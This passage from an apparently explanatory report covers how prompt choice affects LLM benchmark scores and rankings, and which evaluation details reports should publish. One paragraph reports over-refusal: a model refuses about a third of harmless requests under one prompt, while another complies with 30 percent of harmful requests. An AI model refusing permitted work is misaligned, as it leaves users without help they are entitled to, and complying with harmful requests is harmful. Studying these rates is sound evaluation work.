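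Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores on another. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* mostly follows this approach. It uses two optimizers, which are programs that search for good exemplars, and one of them also rewrites the instructions. Neither had access to the test questions. But for each model, the paper reports the highest test score among five prompting methods, so the reported scores still partly reflect luck.

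One of its benchmarks is a detection task, Medec, in which the model looks for errors in 597 clinical texts. These are the scores with the standard prompt, with zero-shot CoT, and with whichever of the five methods scored highest:

| Model | Standard | Zero-shot CoT | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.8% | 61.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 59.5% | 60.8% |
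| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 60.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1% | 53.6% | 56.6% |

Chance could explain the gains of 0.5 to 1.8 points for o3-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o, but it is unlikely to explain Llama's gain of 9.1 points, which moved it from fifth place to third. Most of Llama's gain came from CoT alone.

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. One of the five methods kept the standard instruction and changed only the template around it. This raised Llama's score on GPQA from 40.4 to 55.8 percent and lowered Claude's score on Medec from 62.8 to 58.3 percent.

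### How far rankings move

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* found that switching from the standard prompt to each model's best prompt changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are small. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed by 2.2 with the best prompts, and the error bars overlap in both cases. GPT-4o's rise past Gemini on GSM8K, from 2.9 points behind to 6.5 ahead, is more convincing.

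Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models ranked in the same order under all five prompting methods, but the gaps between them changed. The gap between o3-mini and Claude, for example, fell from about 6 points to 3. Prompt choice therefore affected single-task comparisons and the size of a model's lead more than the overall ranking.

The same is true of the seven models that Manik and Wang tested. They combined four benchmarks into a weighted score and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

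τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Seven models make 21 pairs. Between zero-shot and CoT prompts, τ was 0.905, which means that one pair changed places. Between zero-shot prompts and worked exemplars it was 0.810, so two pairs did. But the changes included first place:

| Model | Zero-shot | CoT | Worked exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 77.6 | 72.4 | 69.9 |
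| Gemma-4-E4B | 75.1 | 74.2 | 75.8 |

The larger Gemma model scores higher than the smaller one with the zero-shot prompt but lower with the other two. When each model gets its best prompt, the larger one leads by 1.8 points, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21 before correcting for multiple comparisons). The smaller model needs less than a third of the memory, so the choice between them would probably depend on cost.

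*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that rankings are stable. In the study, a model reworded nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each, and 34 models answered the reworded questions. Scores fell significantly, but the rankings stayed fairly stable. Two features of the test made that outcome more likely. Every model received the same prompt style, so none had an advantage from CoT or exemplars. The models' average scores also ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and a change of a few points can't reorder models 20 points apart. It could still reorder the leading models, which are often separated by a point or two.

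### When each model has a different best prompt

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with the same ten prompt templates. In one test, the models judged whether the behavior in a short story was acceptable. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with a template that asks for a plan first (96.0 and 92.8 percent), Claude Sonnet 4 with answer-only examples (93.9 percent), and DeepSeek-V3.1 with worked examples (92.4 percent). Any single template would therefore put at least two of the models at a disadvantage, though often a small one. GPT-4.1's three best templates, for example, scored within about a point of each other.

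Another test, closer to detection, required models to refuse harmful requests, some of them disguised, and answer harmless ones. When the prompt appealed to values, Claude complied with 5 percent of the harmful requests, its lowest rate, but also refused about a third of the harmless ones. When assigned a role, GPT-4.1 complied with 30 percent of the harmful requests and refused only 3 percent of the harmless ones. Reporting either rate alone would make one of these combinations of model and prompt look much better than the other.

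Using more tokens didn't reliably improve performance. Assigning the model a role took an average of 572 tokens per item and scored 0.757 on the study's combined measure. A long template that made the model work through a thought experiment took 12,487 tokens and scored 0.224, although it handled the harmful and harmless requests better than some shorter templates did. Thomas and colleagues ran the two templates that used the most tokens on only 50 to 100 of the acceptability questions for each model, compared with 850 to 1,700 for the short ones. They also warn that their rules for extracting answers may have misread long replies.

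The combined measure has a further weakness, because it rescales every result by the best and worst in the study:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Scores rescaled so that the worst prompt gets 0 and the best gets 1 can't be compared between studies, because they depend on which prompts each study includes. If three prompts score 90, 92 and 94 percent, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth prompt that scores 50 percent changes these to 0.91, 0.95 and 1, although none of the three prompts has improved.

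### Prompting gains as training compute

A gain of ten points may be easy to achieve on one benchmark and hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the prompt. The calculation has four steps:

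1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the new prompt.
2. Measure its score p* with the new prompt.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would produce the score p* without the new prompt.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their parameter counts. On GSM8K, the 62B model with worked exemplars scored higher than the 540B model with answer-only exemplars. Written reasoning therefore improved the 62B model's score by at least as much as increasing its training compute by a factor of 540 ÷ 62, or about 9.

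The gain from exemplars varied more. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and several exemplars beat the 175-billion-parameter version with none, a gain equivalent to increasing model size more than 26-fold. On two other benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to only about a twofold increase.

By these figures, giving only one model a CoT prompt on GSM8K would have skewed the comparison as much as giving that model nine times as much training compute. This estimate applies only to that benchmark and the models tested. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from CoT in more recent models, and they have low confidence in any single estimate because they relied on other researchers' results.

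The method also assumes that, without the new prompt, more compute raises the score. But with vanilla prompts on MMLU, Qwen 32B scored lower than Qwen 14B, so step 3 would have no sensible answer. If the program misread the larger model's replies, the calculation would count a scoring error as a benefit of CoT.

The measure leaves out the cost of using the prompt. Training is a one-time cost to developers, but users pay for the extra tokens on every question. Davidson and colleagues estimate that CoT makes each answer up to ten times as expensive.

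### One prompt for all models, or the best prompt for each

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same prompt or tune the prompt for each one. Manik and Wang used a minimal set of shared prompts because they wanted comparable conditions, not the highest scores. Anyone can repeat a test with shared prompts, and no developer can gain an advantage by spending longer on the prompt. Shared prompts also reflect how many people use models, since few users rewrite their prompts for each new model.

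A shared prompt can still favor some models over others. It may suit the model its designers tested it on, and scores can depend more on whether a model follows a particular format than on whether it can do the task. Phi-4-Reasoning's scores are an extreme example.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should optimize the prompt for each model before comparing models. In its tests on GSM8K, model B was the best with the baseline prompt, but model D was the best after a program optimized the instructions and exemplars. A company that used only the baseline prompt to choose a model would miss D, even though it could easily improve the prompt before deploying the model.

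The case for tuning prompts is strongest when a test is meant to show what a model could do if misused. A model may have a dangerous ability that a fixed prompt fails to bring out, and someone else may find a better prompt after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin for such improvements, so that protections begin before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

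Tuning prompts can change how models rank and make them more expensive to run. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) ran 141 prompt optimizations on eight models that solved chess puzzles, for about $800 including the evaluations. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ranked below Luna and Muse before optimization and above both afterward. The new prompts also raised the cost per answer for every model except one. That model had been writing long replies, and the researchers suspect that the new prompt made its reasoning more efficient.

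A developer that tries a thousand prompts will tend to get a higher score than one that tries ten. To prevent this, an evaluator can give every model the same optimizer, the same number of attempts and the same validation questions, then run the final prompts once on new questions. Even then, the optimizer may not pick the best prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* used at most 100 validation questions per benchmark, so few that each candidate prompt's score can have a standard error of up to 5 points.

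The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to. In that study, a shared zero-shot CoT prompt captured nearly all of the benefit of tuning. It raised the average score from 61.4 percent with a plain prompt to 66.2 percent, and the optimizers raised it only to 66.3 percent. However, this was one study of six models, five of which weren't reasoning models, and it measured accuracy. For a detector with a strict limit on false alarms, the best shared prompt might be one without reasoning.

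Evaluators with enough resources should report results from both a shared prompt and prompts tuned for each model. The shared prompt shows how the models compare under one condition, and the tuned prompts show what each model can reach with a stated amount of tuning. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much its score depends on the prompt.

### What a report should state

A reader can check for most of these distortions if the evaluator publishes the following details for every model:

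- the full text of the prompt, including any system prompt and format instruction
- the exemplars, their number, order and labels, and where they came from
- the model version and the effort setting, including defaults that the evaluator left unchanged
- the output limit, whether it includes hidden reasoning, and how many replies reached it
- the extraction rule, the number of replies with no readable answer, how the program scored them, and how often it misread a random sample of the rest
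- the number of samples per item, how the program combined them, and how many prompts the evaluator tried before choosing one
- average input, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output tokens per item, since a single total can't be converted into a cost
- the difference between the models or prompts, with an error bar that takes account of the shared items.

The last of these is called a paired error bar. Let n be the number of items, b the number that only detector A got right, and c the number that only detector B got right. Then:

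difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose A is right on 400 of 500 messages and B on 380, with 40 that only A gets right and 20 that only B gets right. The difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. Treating the two runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval from about −1 to 9, so the evaluator would miss a difference that the data support.

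In a detection test, the evaluator should calculate the difference and its error bar separately for the real cases and the harmless ones.
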